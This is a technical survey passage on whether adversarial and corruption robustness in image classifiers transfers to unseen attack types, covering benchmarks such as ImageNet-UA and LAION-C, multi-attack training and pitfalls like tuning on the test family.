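The main early study of transfer between attacks is *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019). It covers five types of attack: L∞, L2, L1, elastic deformation and JPEG. Elastic deformation warps the picture by shifting pixels short distances, and the JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format stores instead of the pixels. The study uses each type with six or seven different limits on the size of the change, for a total of 32 attacks.

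The researchers trained ResNet-50s on 100 classes of ImageNet, using only attacked images. They trained each network against one type of attack, up to some maximum budget, and then tested it on all 32 attacks. Each attack was designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake at all.

Training against elastic deformation transferred poorly to other attacks. With budgets of 4 or more, it generally raised accuracy on elastic attacks of that strength but lowered it on all the other types of attack. Kang and colleagues describe this as an effect of raising the training budget, so the comparison seems to be with milder elastic training. Gaining robustness to one family of attacks can therefore reduce robustness to others, but this result doesn't show that elastic training is worse than no adversarial training.

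L2 training transferred somewhat better than L∞ training in a comparison of L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with L∞ budgets from 1 to 16. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks and more accurate against everything else. Changing every value by 16 gives an L2 size of about 6,200, well over the 4,800 allowed, so L2 training did not transfer better simply because its budgets included the L∞ ones.

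Neither conclusion requires matching each elastic budget to an equally strong L2 budget. Kang and colleagues limited themselves to patterns that held across a range of budgets, because attack strength may grow with the budget ε at different rates for different attacks.

### Choosing comparable severities

Kang and colleagues suggest how to choose the lowest and highest budgets for each attack. At the lowest, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on clean images. At the highest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of even a network trained against it or change the image enough to confuse people.

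These invented accuracies, in percent, show why a range matters:

| | Weak elastic attack | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained against L2 | 80 | 35 | 2 |
| Trained against elastic | 82 | 65 | 40 |
| Normalised score for L2 training | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If tested only with the weak attack, L2 training would appear to protect against elastic deformation almost as well as elastic training does, but if the same L2-trained network were tested only with the strong attack, L2 training would appear not to help.

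In an appendix, the researchers deliberately produced this kind of error by leaving out the small budgets for L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large budgets for L∞ and L2. In the shortened grid, L1 looked stronger than L∞, L2 or JPEG, and training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic deformation. The full grid contradicts both impressions. Training against other attacks did protect against weak elastic attacks.

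It is just as easy to overestimate how well a defence transfers. In their paper on unforeseen adversaries, Kang and colleagues tested a network trained against L2 attacks with a large budget. The network appeared to resist elastic attacks with small budgets, but the protection didn't extend to stronger elastic attacks with larger budgets.

### A benchmark of unforeseen adversaries

That paper introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark made of attacks that developers should not use in training. Its 2020 version has six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, and optimised versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image with striped patches. For each attack A, the score is

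```
UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six budgets)
             / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)
```

The benchmark score is the average over the six attacks. UAR's denominator is a matched reference, and the six budgets follow stricter versions of the rules above. For example, at the lowest budget, a network trained against the attack must score within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network gets on clean images. Unlike the normalised score used earlier, UAR doesn't subtract the untransformed reference, so a network without adversarial training still scores above zero.

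The table gives clean accuracy in percent and UAR scores for ResNet-50s on the 100 classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attacks | L2 attacks | Six benchmark attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

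Adversarial training clearly transferred to attacks not used in training. The L2-trained network gained 36.7 points over ordinary training, while a network that matched the best trained network on every attack would have gained 86. It improved substantially against everything except fog, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training does badly under random fog. Part of the gain is less impressive than it looks because L1 is similar to L2, but the network also improved against elastic, snow and Gabor attacks.

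Raising the L∞ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the benchmark score by almost 5. A developer who tested only L∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the network with worse general protection.

The 2023 revision by Kaufmann and colleagues has nineteen attacks. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over eight of them, which include overlays of wood grain and coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), shifted colour bands ("glitch") and uneven pixelation. The table shows accuracy in percent for three ResNet-50s and for DINOv2, a large model with extensive pretraining and no adversarial training.

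| Attack | Ordinary | L∞-trained | L2-trained | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| Average (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 27.7 |

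Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L∞ training because its average is 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for L∞. But the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for L2 and 10.4% for L∞. The 2019 grid is better evidence for L2, because L2 training did better there against every type of attack except L∞.

DINOv2 had the best score in the paper but still got nearly three-quarters of attacked images wrong. It is much larger than a ResNet-50 and saw far more data, so the table doesn't show that pretraining is better than adversarial training for a given model. The two may also work better together. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training with PixMix, a method that blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns. UA2 was 15.0% with PixMix alone, 37.3% with L∞ training alone and 45.1% with both. Clean accuracy was 2 points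 higher with both than with L∞ training alone.

The revised score is simpler than the original but lacks some of its safeguards. It has no matched reference, and the paper's results use only medium severity, although the benchmark also defines low and high. A model could therefore rank well because it happens to cope at that strength, which is the risk identified in the 2019 study.

### Training against several attacks at once

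When protection against one attack transfers poorly to others, training against several may not solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that protecting a model against two attacks at once can be impossible in principle, because the two defences may require opposite strategies.

The argument uses artificial data with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A weak feature is nearly useless on its own, but for a positive label the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of about 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

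An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, moving it from 1 to 0.96, but it can lower all 10,000 weak features by 0.04, which takes their sum from 200 to −200. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can lower that sum only to 198, but it can move the strong feature from 1 to −1. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, and a model that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for such data can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

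They proved almost the same result for L∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to a different position. These proofs show that such conflicts can exist, but not that they are common, because real photographs are much less tidy.

On real data the conflict was milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on the worst of several attacks for each image ("max") or on all of them together ("avg"). In most cases, these networks had an extra 5 to 10% error compared with networks trained against each attack separately. They also found that an attacker who mixes L∞ noise with a small rotation can cause more errors than one who must choose between them, so training against both doesn't guarantee protection against their combination.

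*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), improved on these methods with multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step of the search, MSD tries each type of perturbation and keeps the one that increases the error most. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all the attacks on it.

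| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD was only 2.7 points less accurate than dedicated L∞ training on L∞ attacks, and it did much better overall. Tuning explains some of the differences between methods. In a search over training settings on MNIST, only 10% of the "max" networks exceeded 40% accuracy against the worst of the attacks, while around 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50%.

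The L1-trained network is an extremely weak matched reference. It did reasonably well against the gradient-based L1 attack it was trained on, but its accuracy was only 7.9% when Maini and colleagues added attacks that don't use gradients. If an ordinary network got about 0% on L1 attacks, the normalised score from L2 to L1 would be nearly 6, only because the L1 training failed.

Tramèr and Boneh found a similar failure on MNIST, where a network trained against all three types of attack only appeared to resist L1 and L2 attacks. Its misleading gradients caused gradient-based searches to miss its weaknesses, and other attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a defence seem to transfer when it has only stopped the test's search method from working.

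The combined networks in Maini and colleagues' table were trained on all three attacks used to test them, so their gains aren't evidence about new attacks. Tests on attacks left out of training have given mixed results. Kang and colleagues trained jointly against L∞ and L2 attacks, which took twice the computing power of L2 training, but the score on the six benchmark attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9.

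Kaufmann and colleagues report a score of 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark for a network trained by other researchers' method, which learns to generate noise that protects against several L∞, L2 and L1-style attacks at once. The best network trained on a single type of attack scored 21.4%. But elsewhere the same paper lists 45.8% for L2 training on CIFAR-10, apparently with the same architecture, which would reduce the gain from about 30 points to about 5.

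### Which attacks help and which hurt

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, tested transfer between more kinds of attack, most of them from ImageNet-UA. They started with a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L∞ attacks, trained it further on one attack at a time for three passes through the data, and measured how its accuracy against the others changed.

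Training against Gabor noise helped against the widest range of attacks, including elastic and L∞-type attacks, and L1 training also helped with several distortions and weather effects. Training against JPEG attacks reduced other kinds of robustness the most, followed by training against wood grain. Many pairs were asymmetric. For example, L∞ training improved robustness to L2 attacks, but L2 training reduced robustness to L∞ attacks. Summed over all pairs, the change in robustness was slightly negative.

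L2 training raised the L∞ score from 7.3 to 79.6 in the benchmark results above but did harm in the 2026 study, probably because the two started from different kinds of network. An ordinary network has almost no L∞ robustness to lose. The 2026 study's map measures changes from a network that had already trained against L∞ attacks, and further training on something else could undo that robustness.

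The map also needs confirmation. Wang and colleagues describe the training as sequential. If training on each attack started from the network already trained on the previous one, a gain from Gabor noise might partly come from repairing earlier damage, and a different order could give a different map. Training against pixelation even lowered accuracy against pixelation, which the researchers think may reflect instability early in training. Three passes may be too few to distinguish lasting conflicts from temporary ones.

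Calibrated Adversarial Sampling repeatedly estimates how training on each attack affects robustness to the others, and uses those estimates to choose the next attack. With all 21 attacks in training, it raised weighted average accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 33.5% to 51.8%, while choosing attacks at random reached 51.4%. The gap was larger on photographs of house numbers, where the method reached 57.8% and random choice 55.9%. Knowing which pairs of attacks help each other or conflict therefore seems useful, but most of the benefit came from simply including the attacks in training.

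Another experiment added attacks to the training set a few at a time. Accuracy against glitch, kaleidoscope and blur attacks clearly improved once the network trained on them, as did accuracy against prison-bar, whirlpool and polka-dot attacks, which were added later. Before the network had trained on that later group, adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered accuracy against it. Training on more kinds of attack raised average accuracy over all the attacks, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy against those still left out.

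### Spam filters, patches and attack detectors

The same limits appear in spam filtering. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained the language model BERT on a limited set of tricks for disguising spam. Against new tricks of the same kind, the model came within 2.3 points of a version trained on all of them, and sometimes did slightly better. Against different kinds, especially those that change how characters are encoded, protection was much weaker and less consistent.

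Defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns placed on part of an image, can also handle changes within a family better than changes across families. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch detector trained with random augmentation had an accuracy of 0.86 on unseen patches and 0.78 when unseen noise accompanied them. Adding random noise to the training images didn't improve protection against unseen patches and noise.

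Defences that detect attacks may transfer better to new attacks than defences that try to classify the attacked images correctly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on two gradient-based attacks and tested on four others. It distinguished attacked from clean images with 93.5 to 97.5% accuracy. It beat four other detectors on three of the four attacks, and on the fourth an older detector was one percentage point more accurate. Its accuracy was still 87 to 95% on the three attacks tested against a different classifier. These attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that fool both, which would be a much harder test of transfer.

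## When is the test transformation really new to the model?

Leaving a family out of the training transformations doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model. The original images may already vary in the same way, or a training transformation may have much the same effect. A pretrained model's training data may include web images that show the test family, and researchers can leak information about it while tuning. All of this tends to make a model look more general than it is.

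### Stroke width in ordinary digits

The digit experiment has the first of these problems because ordinary MNIST digits already vary in stroke width. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper on DSF that this variation is "implicitly present" in the rotated training digits. A mildly dilated digit may therefore be no thicker than some of the digits the model trained on.

*Morpho-MNIST* provides a way to check by measuring the thickness of each digit's strokes. The software enlarges each image to 112 by 112 pixels, makes every pixel fully on or off, and calculates the distance from each pixel inside the digit to the nearest edge. It then finds the skeleton, the line of pixels along the middle of the stroke, where this distance is half the stroke's width. The digit's thickness is twice the average distance along the skeleton.

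To check a test family, researchers could measure the stroke widths of all the training digits and all the dilated ones. Suppose 99% of the training digits had strokes thinner than 5 pixels (an invented figure). A kernel of 2 would widen a 2.5-pixel stroke to 3.5 pixels, well inside the training range, while a kernel of 4 would widen it to 5.5, outside the range. Researchers could report accuracy separately for digits inside and outside the range, and only the second figure would measure performance on unfamiliar stroke widths.

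The published results for MNIST-DIL don't include this check. Compared with its accuracy on digits at the trained angles, the plain network was 3 points less accurate at kernel 2 and 44 points less accurate at kernel 4. We would expect this if kernel 2 mostly stayed within the natural range and kernel 4 mostly went beyond it. But heavy dilation also destroys information, so the drop is only weak evidence that kernel 4 was outside the range.

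*Morpho-MNIST* found that most digits still looked very plausible at double their original thickness, so its test of detecting abnormal digits used local swellings and broken strokes instead of thickening. Broken strokes are a better candidate for a new family because ordinary handwriting has few of them. They are not necessarily harder to classify, though. A small convolutional network trained on ordinary digits was only about 5 percentage points less accurate on digits with swellings or breaks.

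One way to make stroke width itself newer to the model is to choose the final thickness directly. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) describes how to do this by calculating the amount of erosion or dilation from the ratio between the target thickness and the measured one. Every test digit can then have a stroke width outside the natural range, whatever its original width.

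The other way is to remove thick digits from the training data. *Morpho-MNIST* trained a classifier only on digits thinner than 3 pixels and tested it on digits of all thicknesses. The classifier became clearly more uncertain on digits thicker than about 5 pixels, but its uncertainty didn't rise sharply at 3 pixels. A digit just outside the training range is hardly newer to the model than one just inside, so the test should include digits well beyond the boundary.

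Checking thickness alone can also miss unusual combinations of features. Thicker digits in MNIST tend to be taller, so a short digit with thick strokes may be unfamiliar to the model even if its height and thickness are each common.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

A training transformation can prepare a model for a test family with a different name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with augmentations that didn't include blur, then tested them on motion blur. The geometric augmentations helped a lot, and the colour ones didn't help. The training method laid several transformed copies of a picture over each other, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like a blurred picture.

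They measured this kind of similarity with a network trained without any of the augmentations under study. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x). For a transformation t, they calculated the average change in that list over a fixed set of images:

```
f(t) = average over x of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ]
```

Two transformations are similar if they shift the network's features in the same direction by about the same amount, even if they change different pixels. A corruption such as motion blur is random, so they averaged f over 100 random versions of it to get a single point, c. They then drew 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation method and took the distance from c to the closest one:

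```
minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − c ‖
```

The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose f has only one number and the corruption is at 10. One augmentation method produces transformations at 4, 5 and 6, and another produces them at −8, 1 and 10. The first method's average of 5 is closer to the corruption than the second's average of 1, but only the second method produces the corruption itself. Mintun and colleagues confirmed that rare examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

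They tested the measure on 512 augmentation methods, made from every subset of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. The correlation was strongest for impulse noise, at 0.90. The measure worked badly for the other three corruptions, which were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so a large distance doesn't prove that a test family is new.

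If similarity explains much of augmentation's success, gains should shrink on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a standard network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentations performed. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy several methods gained over default training.

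| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (layers of simple transformations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise from Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (changes to a network's features) | 11.5 | 6.7 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. The new corruptions weren't simply harder, since five other robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation had about the same error on both sets or slightly lower error on the new one.

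AutoAugment's gain on CIFAR-10 shrank relatively little, from 7.6 points on the standard corruptions to 6.1 on the dissimilar ones. Its success in the study by Yin and colleagues therefore probably wasn't mainly due to resemblance between its training transformations and the test corruptions.

The gains on dissimilar corruptions were also uneven, with nearly all of those from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian coming from two of the ten corruptions. Without those two, both methods were within 0.2 points of default training. One of the two was a kind of noise that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually similar to impulse noise, although it was far away by their measure. Researchers should therefore look at the corrupted images as well as measure the distance numerically.

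### Pretraining on pictures from the web

Researchers can at least inspect all the training images of a model trained from scratch on MNIST or ImageNet. But many recent vision models are pretrained on billions of web images, including noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of web images, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images. A model pretrained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to ignore corruption in general or because it has seen the same corruptions before, and its score doesn't show which.

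They responded with a benchmark of six deliberately artificial distortions:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- Vertical lines rebuilds the picture from bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- Stickers covers parts of it with patches from other images.
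- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five severities, and the benchmark has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that these distortions are new. The distance from LAION, measured in the features of a pretrained network, was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on the new images. But a severe version of a familiar distortion could increase both the distance and the number of errors. Photo mosaics and glitch effects are also popular in digital art, so LAION probably contains some of them. It is much harder to prove that a distortion is absent from billions of pictures than to find examples of one that is present, such as blur.

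Low accuracy could also mean that the distortions had made the objects unrecognizable. To rule this out, Li and colleagues took a large model pretrained on LAION and trained it further on ImageNet pictures with all six distortions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
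| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The second column is a matched reference from one model trained on all six families. The images contained enough information for much better performance, so most of the errors before training came from the model.

Li and colleagues also tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models were about as accurate as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and much more accurate on the other three distortions. In 2018, by contrast, people did far better than networks on noise the networks hadn't trained on. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because for each distortion it compares the best of 58 models with the best of only 19 people. Even so, it suggests that large pretrained models have become more robust to strange images, not only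 to the corruptions common on the web.

A benchmark's transformations are new only temporarily. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C, but the dataset and code are public, and a model whose training data were collected after their release may have been trained on them. Outsiders can't check this for a closed model. It is safer to test with transformations invented after the model's training data were collected, and to keep them private until the test is over.

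### Families that are new only for some classes

A transformation can be common in the training data for some classes and rare for others. If a training set has thousands of rotated 3s but only ten 7s, all nearly upright, rotated 7s are still new to the model.

*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) used handwritten Japanese characters, with rotation in one version of the data and erosion and dilation in another. Some classes had many training examples and others had few. The networks were much less invariant to the transformations on the small classes, even with training methods that compensate for unequal class sizes.

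This seems to conflict with the 2021 study of novel objects, where invariance to a trained transformation carried over to classes absent from training. But networks in that study had to match two views of the same object, which encourages them to learn a general way of comparing shapes, whereas a classifier with ten examples of a 7 can memorise them.

Average accuracy across all classes can hide this problem, especially if the test set has the same imbalance as the training set. Researchers should therefore count the training examples for each combination of class and family, and report accuracy for each class. They can also leave some combinations out of training, for example by rotating every digit except the 7s, to measure how well an invariance learned on some classes transfers to the others.

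### Tuning on the test family

Even if the model never trains on images from the test family, that family can influence it through the choice of settings. A researcher might train twenty versions on rotated digits alone, with different learning rates or penalties, then test them all on dilated digits and publish the version that does best.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They compared nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection had several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and they held one domain out at a time. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and picked the best in three ways:

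- by accuracy on new images from the training domains
- by leaving out each training domain in turn and averaging the accuracy on the one left out
- by accuracy on images from the test domain itself, which they call an oracle and don't consider a valid benchmark.

The largest effect was on Colored MNIST, where the relationship between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. The table gives percentage accuracy for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method designed to ignore such unstable relationships.

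| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving out each training domain | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM appeared almost 12 points better than ordinary training when the methods were tuned on the test domain, but there was no difference when they were tuned on the training domains. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On rotated digits, the accuracy of both methods varied by at most 0.2 points.

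The digit studies may have a similar problem. For DSF, Jaiswal and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of two penalties, with four values for each, but they don't report which data they used to choose among them. If all sixteen were equally good and single runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of sixteen runs would on average look about 0.35 points better than a typical one. That is nearly the whole gain of 0.4 points at kernel 4, though far less than the gain of 2.7 points under erosion. Averaging over five runs, as in the final table, reduces this chance effect. It doesn't remove the advantage of penalties that suit dilation, if they were chosen by their results on dilation.

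Tuning on new rotated digits avoids the leak, but it favours settings that are good for rotation and may select a network too specialised to handle other transformations. The design therefore needs a third family. For example, a researcher could train on rotated digits, choose the settings by accuracy on blurred digits, and test the chosen network once on dilated digits. Blur then stands in for an unknown change, and dilation does not influence the training or the choice of settings.

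Mintun and colleagues similarly recommend validation corruptions that are unlike the test corruptions. They compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, and point out that both are tiny, with about 10 and 15 members. In ordinary machine learning, nobody would tune on such a small test set and expect the score to generalize. ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for validation, but they consider these too similar to the main fifteen.

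Tuning on a third family of transformations makes the final score more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, choosing settings by leaving out training domains gave slightly worse results on average than choosing them with new images from the training domains, even when Colored MNIST was excluded. If researchers tune on the test family, they should at least disclose it, limit the number of attempts and give every competing method the same advantage.

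### Fifteen adapters or one

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) shows how several of these problems can occur together. It presents Drift-TTA, a method for repairing the effect of corruption inside a pretrained network. The method leaves the network unchanged and adds small trainable parts called adapters to its layers. Training moves each layer's representation of a corrupted image towards its representation of the clean image. An online version also adjusts the strength of each correction on unlabelled test images. A "source-free" version needs no clean images, because its adapters learn to undo extra corruption added to an image that is already corrupted.

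One leave-one-family-out test used the fifteen standard corruptions, with a separate adapter trained for each one left out. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the online version with clean targets averaged 78.2% accuracy at the highest severity, compared with 61.6% for the unadapted network and 75.7% for PEA, the best earlier method in the comparison.

That 78.2% is the average score of fifteen separately trained adapters, each trained on every corruption except the one it was tested on. Someone deploying the system would have one adapter and wouldn't know which corruption to leave out. Like cross-validation, the average still gives a useful estimate of how well the training recipe handles one unseen type of corruption. But the earlier methods each used one model for all the corruptions, so the comparison with them isn't equal.

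When one corruption was held out for testing, similar ones stayed in the training set. For example, the adapter tested on Gaussian noise had trained on shot and impulse noise. Drift-TTA beat PEA by 15 points on Gaussian noise, 14 on shot noise and 3.5 on impulse noise, and these three results account for most of its average lead of 2.5 points. PEA was better by 7 points on fog and 11 on low contrast, and the fifteen corruptions include nothing as similar to either of these. Training on similar corruptions didn't always help. The source-free version lowered accuracy on impulse noise from 54.1% to 45.3%, even though it had trained on the other two kinds of noise.

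Sabour and colleagues recognised the problem with the fifteen adapters and ran a second test. They trained one adapter on all fifteen corruptions and tested it on the benchmark's four extra corruptions. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the highest severity.

| Corruption | No adaptation | PEA | Drift-TTA, one adapter, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 38.8 | 64.3 | 80.3 |
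| Gaussian blur | 70.6 | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Spatter | 85.3 | 87.3 | 86.9 |
| Saturation | 80.7 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| Average | 68.9 | 79.5 | 83.4 |

A single adapter clearly can work, and its average lead over PEA is larger than in the first test. But Mintun and colleagues had considered these same four corruptions too similar to the main fifteen. Speckle noise resembles the three kinds of noise in training, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Drift-TTA improved accuracy by 41.5 points on speckle noise and 14.0 on Gaussian blur, but by only 1.6 on spatter and 1.2 on saturation, where PEA did better. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where the single adapter averaged 68.4% and PEA 67.6%, with the single adapter ahead on speckle noise and blur and behind on the other two.

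Using one adapter therefore fixed the unequal comparison without making the test corruptions much newer to the model. A stricter version would leave out whole groups of similar corruptions, such as all the noise, and then test one adapter on corruptions chosen to be far from the training set. Even that wouldn't be enough for the experiments with CLIP, because it was pretrained on captioned pictures from the web, which already included noisy photographs.

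## Which transformations should a model not ignore?

A model should ignore a transformation only if the right answer stays the same. The tests described so far rely on the answer staying the same, because they score transformed images against their original labels. If a transformation changes the right answer, a model that gives the new answer is marked wrong.

Let o(x) be the label a careful person would give to image x. A transformation t is label-preserving for x if o(t(x)) = o(x), and label-changing if o(t(x)) is some other label. In a third case, nobody could label t(x). *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive language models are to prompt wording, excludes the last two cases by counting a change as preserving only if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it.

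### The 6 and the 9

Whether rotation preserves the label depends on the digit and the angle. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9. The largest angle in the digit experiment was 65 degrees, which is too small to cause this problem.

Larger rotations can affect accuracy considerably. Kwon, Choi and Ryu (2023), in *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations*, rotated MNIST digits by random angles between 0° and 360°, shifted them, and used a system to group them without labels. The groups matched the true classes for 90.4% of the digits, and the system often confused 6s with 9s. With the 9s removed, accuracy was 98%. About a fifth of MNIST digits are 6s or 9s, so a system that identified all the other digits correctly and guessed between these two would score about 90%. Most of the errors were probably unavoidable, although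 some people write 6s and 9s differently enough to tell them apart at any angle.

Mourdoukoutas, Federici and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks*, removed all 6s and 9s before training and testing on rotations, because a rotated 6 can look like a 9. The remaining labels stay valid, but the result covers only eight digits. Limiting the rotation angle also keeps the labels valid, without removing any digits.

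### Broken strokes and filled loops

Erosion and dilation can also change a digit's label. If the pen left only a thin line at the upper right of an 8, erosion can delete that line and leave something like a 6. Dilation can fill a loop. Here are two rows of pixels, one crossing a loop and one crossing a solid blot, with a window of three:

```
across a loop    1 0 0 1   →   1 1 1 1
across a blot    1 1 1 1   →   1 1 1 1
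```

Every window in the first row contains a 1, so the gap closes. Both rows now look the same, so no model could tell from the result which one had a gap. In general, a kernel of size k closes gaps up to k − 1 pixels wide, so a kernel of size 4 closes gaps of up to three pixels.

A filled loop doesn't necessarily make a digit unreadable, because its outline may still identify it. The damage depends on how often different digits end up looking the same. If z stands for a transformed image and y for a label, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

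```
best accuracy = sum over z of [ max over y of P(y, t(x) = z) ]
```

For example, suppose a certain blob was originally an 8 in 60% of cases and a 3 in the other 40%. A model does best by always answering 8, and it is still wrong 40% of the time.

### Is the evidence still there?

A low score on a test family can therefore mean that the model failed to use evidence still in the image, or that the transformation destroyed the evidence. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking people to label the transformed images or by testing a matched reference on them, as Li and colleagues did for LAION-C. If either does well, the evidence survived.

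Poor results are harder to interpret. People can miss evidence that a network can use, and a matched reference can be low because its training went badly. A high matched reference can also mislead, because the network may have found a shortcut. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8. A network trained on heavily dilated digits could therefore learn to call the biggest blobs 8s. Because either check can mislead, it's worth doing both.

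Jaiswal and colleagues didn't report how accurately people, or a network trained on dilated digits, can classify MNIST-DIL, so it's unclear how much of the plain network's drop to 53.4% at kernel 4 was avoidable. Some of it was, because the split network reached 60.6%, but the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to nearly 100%. If a network trained on these dilated digits reached 95%, most of the drop would be due to the plain network. If it reached only 63%, the split network might already be close to the limit. Having a few people label a few hundred of the digits would probably be enough to tell these cases apart.

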